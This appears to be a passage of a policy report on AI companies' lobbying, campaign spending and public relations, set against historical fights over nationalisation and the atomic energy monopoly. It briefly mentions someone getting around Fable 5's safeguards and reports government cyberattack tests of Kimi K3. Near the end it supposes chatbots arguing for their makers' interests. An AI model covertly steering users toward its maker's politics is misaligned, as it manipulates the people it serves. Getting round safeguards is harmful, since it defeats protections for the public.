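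Signing committed a company to little, because the letter did not oppose any particular measure. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and even after signing, OpenAI described the progress of Chinese models as a reason for a national framework. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said a ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping China's army or terrorists. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic could therefore truthfully deny wanting a ban while seeking policies that would hurt Moonshot, a competitor.

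Both camps said their approach would beat China. Supporters of restrictions said that Chinese developers were stealing American technology and that their models were a security risk. Opponents said the United States would lead only if its companies could build on the cheapest good models, many of which were Chinese. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Fortune (2026) doubted the high-minded language on every side and looked for commercial motives. Nvidia, for example, has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to those who run them.

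The administration backed off for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive. In August it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, while policy on Chinese models remained unresolved. The following month, though, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The companies' campaign was probably not the only reason. Industry officials had expected no harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September, and TechRadar reported that the White House had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, to avoid raising tensions.

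### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate, quoted by CFR, was three to six months.

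Comparing test scores can make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small difference in scores can represent months of work if models already score close to the maximum. Changing the tests can make the gap look larger. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in December, while the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had added harder software and science tasks in late October. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the previous version and now ranks twelfth. Qi thinks the new tests measure models' abilities more fairly, so they may have exposed a gap that already existed as well as recording new American progress. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible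 lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3's coding scores alarmed Washington, but a week later it trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests run by the British and American governments. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

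Companies disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable on an industrial scale and of using banned Nvidia servers. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead. Qi and Luong give more credit to Chinese engineering, such as new model architectures and cheaper training methods. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

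The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, and a model trained on their outputs cannot copy answers they don't give. This explanation fits the evidence but doesn't prove that Moonshot copied anything.

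The China argument depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on the outputs of American models. If they rely on them heavily, slowing American frontier development would slow them too, and a joint project that kept its best models private would cut off their supply. If they rely mainly on their own research, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by almost a month. Companies that blame distillation for China's progress therefore weaken their own case against a pause, though they strengthen the case for guarding their models.

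### The reply that a race endangers both countries

Critics of the race answer that a lead is worth little if developers win it by building something nobody can control. When one country speeds up, the other has a reason to spend less time on safety, and a resulting accident could spread beyond both. Suppose that racing cuts the chance of China winning from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 5% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, racing raises the total risk from 25% to 30%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who invoke China often count only the lower chance of China winning.

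This reply works better for an agreement than for a restriction on one country. If American developers stopped while China continued at full speed, the accident could still happen, and the United States would have less influence over how. A joint project without China has the same weakness, because its members would stop racing each other but might hurry to stay ahead of China, as a single American company would.

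### When governments have listened

The argument has worked best on the executive branch, when a restriction threatened many American businesses and officials could drop it without a vote. The diffusion rule and the proposed measures against Chinese models both met those conditions. It also helped that customers had alternatives. In July 2026 these were cheap Chinese models they already used, so the losses were easy to imagine.

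The argument has worked less well against laws with small costs and against sudden security fears. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws invoked the race with China, but the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. In June 2026, days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Insurance Journal (2026) called the order unprecedented. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported Sacks' warning that limits on access to American models would undermine Trump's own strategy for winning the race. A group of senators later said that such restrictions created "an opening for the PRC", according to Fortune (2026).

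A government that wanted a joint project would probably adopt the China argument and present the project as the way to combine the allies' chips and researchers and beat China. Excluded firms would then have to argue about whether monopolies innovate, which is harder to put in a slogan. They might still find support among the companies that signed in July, most of which use frontier models without training them and feared depending on two suppliers. The project could try to win over those companies by guaranteeing cheap access.

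## Campaign spending by AI companies and their investors

Lobbying works best on officials who are already sympathetic, so AI companies and their investors also try to influence who holds office. Their main tool is the super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections.

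### How a super PAC network works

Donors usually pay into a lead committee, which passes money to one affiliate that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. This lets the same donors help candidates in both parties' primaries under names that suit each party's voters. A linked non-profit runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Money can also move through companies that disclose little. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the largest AI network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

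The advertisements rarely mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one, paid for by Leading the Future's Republican arm, that presented Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". Its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". An advertisement like this doesn't have to persuade voters about AI. It only has to help the candidate win, and the candidate can find out who paid for it.

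The AI networks copied this method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake raised a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation, and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it also claimed a 91% win rate that year. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

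### The rival networks

Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, mainly seeks a single federal framework that would pre-empt stronger state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* records $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent on 50 races. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the network announced in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be money held by its non-profit, Build American AI.

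Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. It supports state AI laws and opposes a federal freeze on them unless there are adequate national safeguards. Its non-profit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic contributed $40 million to the group. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and several of the company's researchers gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

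Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. But Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that the non-profit is the largest donor to the network's Democratic super PAC. The restriction may make little difference, because the non-profit can spend Anthropic's donation on public education and other donors' money on campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* quotes critics who suspect that the policies Anthropic promotes would benefit its business.

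The two networks disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office.

Meta concentrates its campaign spending on state elections. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* lists four super PACs that together have more than $65 million from Meta, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Forge the Future. Meta and Google also created a $10 million committee for California's legislative races. Totals for congressional elections exclude this state spending, which would be less useful against a joint project because state legislators do not vote on treaties or federal statutes.

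### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, was running in the Democratic primary. By mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had put up its first $450,000 in reply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March each network produced a poll suggesting its advertisements were working.

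On June 23 Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Lasher telling the AI companies that he "won't be taking [his] cues from either of you". Published spending totals for the race range from $21 million to more than $40 million, mostly because they cover different groups.

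| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $8.1 million | Leading the Future, against Bores | Sataua |
| $13.2 million | Public First's Democratic arm, for Bores | Citation Needed |
| $15.0 million | The same committee, for Bores | Transformer |
| $19 million | All AI-focused groups supporting Bores | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks together | Sledge |
| $27 million | All AI-focused groups on both sides | Rogelberg |
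| Over $40 million | All outside spending, whatever its source | Sataua |

The gap between $13.2 million and $15.0 million is harder to explain, because both trackers use federal filings. Committees report large expenditures within 24 hours and again in their regular reports. Trackers that match these reports differently, or miss corrections, could get different totals.

Leading the Future got little for its $8.1 million, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too and supported a moratorium on building data centres. He might also have won without its help, since Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him, and people expected him to beat Bores.

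Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks helped Bores. He says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had $19 million of support from AI-focused groups, which would probably have raised his standing without any backlash.

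### The November results

News reports often combined AI money with crypto money, which was more than twice as large. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner on the morning after the election, and the side the two industries backed had lost nine of them. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio race that returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate.

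AI groups mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These are some of the closer races in which the two main networks had spent money, including money spent earlier in the primaries:

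| Race | Network's choice | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
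| Florida 25th | Public First for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

All five of the networks' losing candidates were Republicans, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted about four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. The results therefore reflect the parties' standing with voters more than the effect of AI money.

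South Carolina is the race where the money is most likely to have done harm. Graham was defending a normally safe Republican seat that she had held only since July, after her brother Lindsey died. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website with that name. A group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement saying that data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign. But Graham had also said in a debate that "we need to build data centers" (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Andrews could have attacked her for that even if the industry had spent nothing.

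### Win rates and what the industry made of them

After the election, Fairshake's spokesman said that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed 74 certain winners and guessed correctly in half of 18 evenly matched races would have a 90% win rate without changing any result.

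Leading the Future had also publicized easy victories. In March, after three of its candidates won Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, its spokesman called them future "champions for innovation in Congress". Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that two of the three, Gober and Jessica Steinmann, had won more than half the vote in their Texas primaries, so neither race was close. The network had spent nearly $1.3 million on the pair.

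Spending on candidates who are sure to win can still buy influence. White thinks crypto groups use it to reward loyalty, and a legislator in a safe seat may vote on AI for decades. A win rate can't measure that kind of influence because it counts election results, not votes in Congress.

The industry claimed less success as the year went on. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto did not take credit when Bores lost, and said only that the network would keep backing supporters of a national framework. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called November's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That was a generous reading, since most of the Republicans it had backed in the closest races also lost.

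### Deterrence and publicity

The networks may care less about winning any one seat than about influencing other politicians. Before the New York primary, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single junior member of Congress would hardly affect AI regulation, and that a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress made the same point to Rogelberg. Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help.

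Some evidence suggests that the threat failed. Lasher did not soften his position. In Utah, Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign, and won a seat in the state senate. But public examples like these will make deterrence look weaker than it is, because a politician who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no evidence.

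Leading the Future also did little to keep the threat credible. Nearly all of its spending against candidates targeted Bores, even though it still had $34 million in cash in late October.

The spending drew attention to AI, which an industry that wants light regulation might have preferred to avoid. Bores said his race showed that an issue people had thought minor was "actually at the forefront". *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches by candidates who named these subjects, including one in which Brown said "I do not work for data centers". Still, AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, though it had risen faster than any other issue. Many voters were angry about data centres near their homes, but they did not necessarily have a view on who should train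 frontier models.

### Excluded firms against admitted ones

A joint project could split Leading the Future. If OpenAI won a place in the project and most start-ups did not, Brockman and the venture investors would no longer want the same thing. Andreessen and Horowitz have given twice as much as the Brockmans, so the excluded side might keep the larger share of the money. But their firm has also invested in OpenAI, and it might rather protect that stake than fight for its smaller companies.

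The admitted firms would probably have more to spend, because they would share in a government-backed monopoly. The 2026 results suggest this advantage would matter least in prominent races. Bores lost even though he had more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him, and Brown won despite $64 million of crypto spending. In both races, journalists told voters where the money came from, and an excluded firm could make sure they did so again.

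Money may count for more in primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters know little about the candidates. Crypto groups did best in these races. By White's count, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners. Firms admitted to the project could use primaries to fill safe seats with its supporters, by running advertisements that never mention the project.

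Excluded firms would have an advantage because they would be trying to block a measure rather than pass one. They could defeat a treaty with the votes of only 34 senators, and could look for them among incumbents in safe seats. Admitted firms could offer those senators more, but a politician can benefit from both sides' money without committing to either. For example, in the 2026 race for governor of Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to the pre-emption that Leading the Future wanted.

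## Public relations campaigns against nationalisation

The AI industry's election advertisements in 2026 mostly avoided the subject of AI. Earlier industries that faced public ownership tried to change voters' minds about it. British sugar refiners and American doctors got what they wanted. The American electricity companies' campaign prompted a federal investigation, and British coal and steel owners lost their businesses to nationalisation.

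### Mr Cube and British sugar

In April 1949 Britain's governing Labour Party published a plan to nationalise sugar refining after the next election. Its main target was Tate & Lyle, which refined about 53% of the country's sugar. The company's directors asked to put their case to Labour's policy committee, which refused to see them. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1953), the directors had already hired Aims of Industry, a public relations company, on March 31 for £5,000 a year and set aside £75,000 for its expenses.

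Tate & Lyle used its sugar packets to campaign against nationalisation. It sold 2 million cartons a day, and TIME reported that it printed slogans such as "Tate, Not State" on them. Later that summer it added Mr Cube, a cartoon sugar lump who warned shoppers that a state takeover would cost them money and leave them with less sugar.

Many shoppers could not avoid the slogans. The government still rationed sugar, and according to a letter defending the company in The Spectator's *Propaganda and the Election* (1950), wartime zoning rules stopped people from choosing their refiner. Hansard (1949) records that in July an MP told the Commons the packets were upsetting trade unionists who handled them. The Ministry of Food said it had no power to intervene.

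Aims of Industry also made films and gave away ration-book holders, while shopkeepers handed out millions of leaflets. Lord Lyle, Tate & Lyle's president and a former Conservative MP, warned shareholders that a state monopoly would mean higher prices, lower quality and less choice, much as Thierer now argues about AI. The campaign only needed customers to prefer the status quo. Ministers drew more attention to it by attacking Mr Cube in public. The historian Ron Noon quotes a Tate & Lyle director who later thanked them for publicity the company could never have achieved alone.

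The campaign was cheap. By October 1, 1949, Aims of Industry had spent about £29,400, roughly half of it on fighting nationalisation, while the company's share capital was more than £8 million.

At the election in February 1950, Labour's majority fell from well over 100 seats to single figures. The next King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, didn't mention nationalising sugar, and neither did Labour's 1951 manifesto, according to *Memories of the '60's* (2022), a local history blog. The Conservatives won that year and dropped the remaining plans. The historian David Kynaston, quoted in *Tate & Lyle's Mr. Cube* (2013), calls the campaign "astonishingly effective". It probably did more to prevent sugar's nationalisation than to reduce Labour's seats, because the Conservatives had been attacking rationing and shortages for years and voters had many other grievances.

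Tate & Lyle then deducted its anti-nationalisation spending from its taxable profits, and the tax authority objected. The company won in the House of Lords in *Morgan v Tate & Lyle Ltd* (1954). Lord Morton found that its only purpose in spending the money was to prevent the seizure of its business and assets. Under the ruling, money spent to save a trade from destruction counts as money spent for that trade.

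The company's barrister conceded that the deduction would have failed if the government had planned to buy the company's shares, because a change of shareholders leaves the trade intact. On that reasoning, a British AI firm could deduct the cost of fighting a training ban more easily than the cost of fighting a plan like Sanders', which would transfer stock. American firms could deduct neither, because US tax law does not allow deductions for trying to sway the public on legislation.

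### The American doctors' campaign

After unexpectedly winning the 1948 presidential election, Harry Truman pressed Congress for tax-funded insurance covering everyone's hospital, medical and dental care. The plan would have made insurance public but left doctors and hospitals private. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represented about two-thirds of doctors, still saw it as a threat to their income and independence. It charged each member an extra $25, according to The New Yorker's *Inside the American Medical Association's Fight Over Single-Payer Health Care* (2022), and raised $3.5 million.

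The AMA hired Clem Whitaker and Leone Baxter, a married couple who ran the country's first political public relations firm. They had already helped to defeat public health insurance in California, where the first bill failed by a single vote. Whitaker planned to discredit Truman's proposal by calling it "socialized medicine", and to sign people up for private insurance so that fewer would want a public scheme. Baxter thought lobbying senators directly was unnecessary if the campaign could first persuade voters at home.

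Their firm sent doctors about 50 million printed items, many of them pamphlets for patients, and asked them to recommend private insurance during appointments. Doctors also persuaded local clubs to pass prewritten resolutions and send them to Congress. Before the 1950 midterm elections, the AMA bought newspaper advertisements across the country and invited other businesses to run matching ones. Those businesses spent $19 million, more than five times what the levy had raised. Truman's officials planned their own publicity campaign but never ran it.

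Gallup found that support for Truman's plan fell from 59% in 1949 to 24% by the end of the campaign, and Congress never voted on the plan. Some of the drop may be due to how the questions were worded, because pollsters gradually adopted the campaign's preferred word, "compulsory".

Alsan, Neberai and Ye (2024), in *Interest Groups, Ideology, and Indirect Lobbying*, tried to isolate the campaign's effect. The revised version, Alsan and Neberai's *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?* (2024), scores each place's exposure by adding two measures:

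- pamphlets per person, multiplied by the share of local doctors who belonged to the AMA;
- newspaper advertising per person, multiplied by the share of adults with more than five years of schooling, a stand-in for newspaper readers.

The economists put both measures on a common scale and gave them equal weight. They then compared how opinion and insurance enrolment changed in heavily and lightly exposed places, allowing for differences in income and union membership. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, or about one more pamphlet or advertisement for every ten people, lowered support for Truman's plan by about six percentage points. It also raised enrolment in private medical insurance by two points, roughly a fifth of the growth after the campaign began.

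These are good estimates of how much more opinion moved in places that saw more of the campaign. But they don't measure how much of the national fall the campaign caused, because something else could have moved opinion everywhere at once. The economists also had only two earlier surveys that asked specifically about the administration's plan, so they could not check the previous trend very well.

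The evidence that the campaign affected politicians is more tentative. Republican legislators from more exposed areas were more likely to oppose the plan and to use the campaign's language, but the economists found no convincing evidence that exposure changed the Republican vote share. The AI super PACs have so far struggled to change who gets elected to Congress, but the AMA may have influenced Congress without doing so.

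### The electricity companies and the federal inquiry

In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association, whose members produced more than 90% of US electricity, campaigned against public power. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by DeSmog (2023), call this one of the largest propaganda campaigns. The association worked through schools, colleges and the press, so people could easily mistake the industry's case for teaching or news.

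In the mid-1920s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concluded that it had no authority to investigate spending to control publicity about public ownership, according to one of its annual reports. In 1928, however, it began an inquiry for the Senate that lasted seven years and filled 96 volumes, according to the FTC's history of its hearings. TIME's *Power Probe* reports that investigators examined the propaganda first and then the companies' finances. One volume, *Public utilities. Utility corporations* (1936), deals entirely with publicity and propaganda.

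By then the business empire of Samuel Insull, who had controlled the association, had collapsed. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, in 1933 and restricted utility holding companies in 1935. *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program* (Jenness, 1938) includes the propaganda in the history behind these policies. The propaganda was probably a minor cause, because the Depression and Insull's failure gave voters much stronger reasons to distrust the industry. Even so, the companies had paid for a campaign that gave their opponents evidence against them, although they kept most of the industry in private hands.

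### Coal and steel

Labour came to power in 1945 pledged to nationalise coal and steel. The state took over the coal mines in 1947 and compensated their owners. Even some opponents of nationalisation accepted this. In a Telenews newsreel about sugar (1949), for example, one speaker opposed taking over any industry except the mines.

Bamber (1984), in *Relations between British Steel and its Employees*, calls steel the most bitterly contested of the post-war nationalisations. The minister responsible, George Strauss, argued that steel capacity was the best single measure of a country's war potential, so the nation should decide how much to build. Supporters of a joint project could make the same argument about compute. Kelf-Cohen (1973), in *Steel*, describes steel nationalisation as "in no way popular" but says the government pushed it through with great determination.

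Parliament passed the steel law in 1949. After the 1950 election, opponents argued that the government had no mandate to use it, but ministers went ahead with their tiny majority. On February 15, 1951, the law took full effect and a public corporation took over 92 companies, according to The Spectator (1959). The same government had already dropped its plan to nationalise sugar, which would have needed a new bill. For steel, ministers only had to carry out an existing law.

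The Conservatives returned most of the steel industry to private owners, and the steel companies campaigned to keep it that way. The trade magazine Commercial Motor cites an Oxford study that put spending on politically relevant publicity before the 1959 election at £1,435,000, including money from steel interests. Polls that year showed majorities of three or four to one against more state ownership, and Labour lost the election. But a later Labour government renationalised steel in 1967, once it had a secure majority.

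### Why some campaigns worked

Timing explains these results better than popularity does. Tate & Lyle and the AMA were fighting proposals that still needed a vote, so politicians could quietly drop them. The steel companies had public opinion on their side but could not stop the government, because the nationalisation law had already passed.

Coal owners lost their fight against nationalisation even though coal heated British homes, so having a product in every home was not enough. Tate & Lyle benefited from its sugar packets, which let it reach almost every voter for free. Doctors had a greater advantage because patients already trusted them and met them in private. The electricity companies had to rely on the public's trust in teachers and newspapers, which made it more damaging when the companies' role was discovered. Tate & Lyle put its own name in its slogan, so its critics had much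 less to uncover.

The AMA could also promote a private substitute. Enrolment in private medical plans tripled to about 30 million between the start of the campaign and 1954. Each new member had less need of a public scheme, which continued to help the AMA after its advertising ended. Tate & Lyle did not need a substitute because its customers were already buying its sugar. There are too few cases to say exactly how much each of these advantages mattered.

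### Could AI firms do the same?

AI executives would start with much less goodwill than doctors had. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), only 9% thought the companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public. 49% said the government should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% said the companies should.

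Lord Lyle's warnings about the state might also persuade fewer people today. In 2019, 58% of American voters considered big government a greater threat to the country's future than Big Tech, and 35% said the opposite. By June 2026, 52% considered Big Tech the greater threat and 47% big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. That split is fairly even, so an argument against state control could still find a large audience.

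Support for public ownership may also be less firm than it looks. Verasight found that 69% of respondents favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, or 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders. Before the AMA's campaign, Truman's plan had nearly 70% support in the surveys that Alsan and Neberai used. TNW's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) points out that redistribution tends to poll better as a general idea than as a specific plan. A joint project is also harder to like than a share in AI profits, because it would give foreign governments votes over American technology and might not pay voters anything.

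Distrust of AI companies could even help an excluded firm. A joint project that hired one of the leading laboratories would give a monopoly to executives most people do not trust. An excluded firm could attack that choice even if the public did not like the firm either. Small businesses and university researchers would make the case better than the firm could, since they could explain what they would lose if open-weight models disappeared. But if the firm paid them secretly, it would risk repeating the electricity companies' mistake.

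AI companies could campaign through their chatbots, as was once done on sugar packets, but they would reach fewer people. In the Fox News poll, 18% of voters used AI every day and 53% rarely or never did. A chatbot that argued for its maker's interests would also confirm fears about AI companies' power. An openly labelled notice in an app would be safer, but easier to ignore.

Some companies are already looking for an alternative to nationalisation. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman privately discussed a smaller public stake with Sanders. This might weaken demand for nationalisation, as private insurance weakened demand for Truman's health insurance plan, but it would do little against a joint project whose supporters mainly want safety. Independent safety standards would address their concerns more directly, and 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported these even if they slowed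 development. Excluded firms would need to offer such standards before legislators voted, and those that had spent years fighting them would struggle to be convincing.

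## How the US government monopoly on atomic energy was opened to private firms

The companies in those campaigns were defending businesses they already owned. In 1946 the US government took sole control of atomic energy before a private industry existed, so companies that wanted to build nuclear power stations had to persuade the government to allow it, which Congress did in 1954. Excluded AI firms would face a similar task if they failed to stop a joint project and later had to get frontier development reopened to them.

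### What the 1946 Act reserved to the government

President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, a year after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The law put five civilian commissioners in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee of Congress to oversee it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed among its purposes government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, mainly uranium-235 and plutonium, which can power either a bomb or a reactor.

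*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nobody outside the government could own fissionable material or the plants that made or used it. Everyone who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors had to pass a security investigation, and the Act created a new class of secret information called "restricted data". Section 11 revoked existing patents that were useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and barred new ones. The owners of revoked patents were entitled to compensation.

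Congress argued mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme, and much less about whether the government should own it. Some very conservative politicians who had spent their careers fighting big government championed the monopoly. Supporters of a joint project might likewise win over free-market politicians by presenting it as a matter of national security.

The Commission left most of the work to contractors kept on from the wartime bomb project. Union Carbide enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. According to Time, these two companies at one point held almost half of the Commission's contracts with major companies by value. They were learning the technology at public expense while the law kept most other companies away from it.

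### The Monsanto offer and the study groups

In 1947 the Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, began looking for ways to involve industry. He set up an advisory group, led by the president of Detroit Edison, that could search the Commission's secret work for commercial possibilities. After a year the group recommended releasing more technical information. In August 1949 the Commission let a second group, led by the utility executive Philip Sporn, examine its reactor data. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that month, and the Commission turned back to weapons.

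Lilienthal resigned in February 1950. In June he wrote in Collier's magazine that no Soviet industrial monopoly was "more completely owned by the state" than America's atomic industry, and called for the repeal of the Act he had administered.

That summer his friend Charles Thomas, an executive at the Monsanto Chemical Company, proposed to the Commission that Monsanto design, build and run reactors at its own expense to produce both electricity and plutonium. Nobody expected the electricity to compete with coal power on price, but the government would buy the plutonium for bombs, and that income would make up the difference. Monsanto would also gain access to secret reactor data. Thomas had held a senior post in the wartime bomb project, and his timing was good because the Commission needed more plutonium. Even so, according to Time's *Corporations*, Monsanto spent months approaching the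 Commission before it was let in.

Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison made a similar proposal in the autumn. In January 1951 the Commission announced a programme that let selected companies study its reactor data and report on whether private reactors were practical. It did not let them build anything. Four groups took part:

- Monsanto and Union Electric
- Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison
- Commonwealth Edison and the Public Service Company of Northern Illinois
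- Pacific Gas and Electric and the engineering company Bechtel

The Commission then temporarily stopped considering further proposals because its staff and laboratories were too busy, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1951). It held a second round in 1952. According to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952), Dow and Detroit Edison had by then offered to start a $250,000 programme of further studies and development, which the Commission accepted.

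The Commission published the four groups' reports in May 1953. According to Physics Today, all four groups concluded that dual-purpose reactors were technically feasible and that selling plutonium would reduce the cost of the electricity. This was a much weaker claim than saying nuclear power could pay for itself, because the savings depended on the government continuing to buy plutonium for bombs.

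### From the hearings to the 1954 Act

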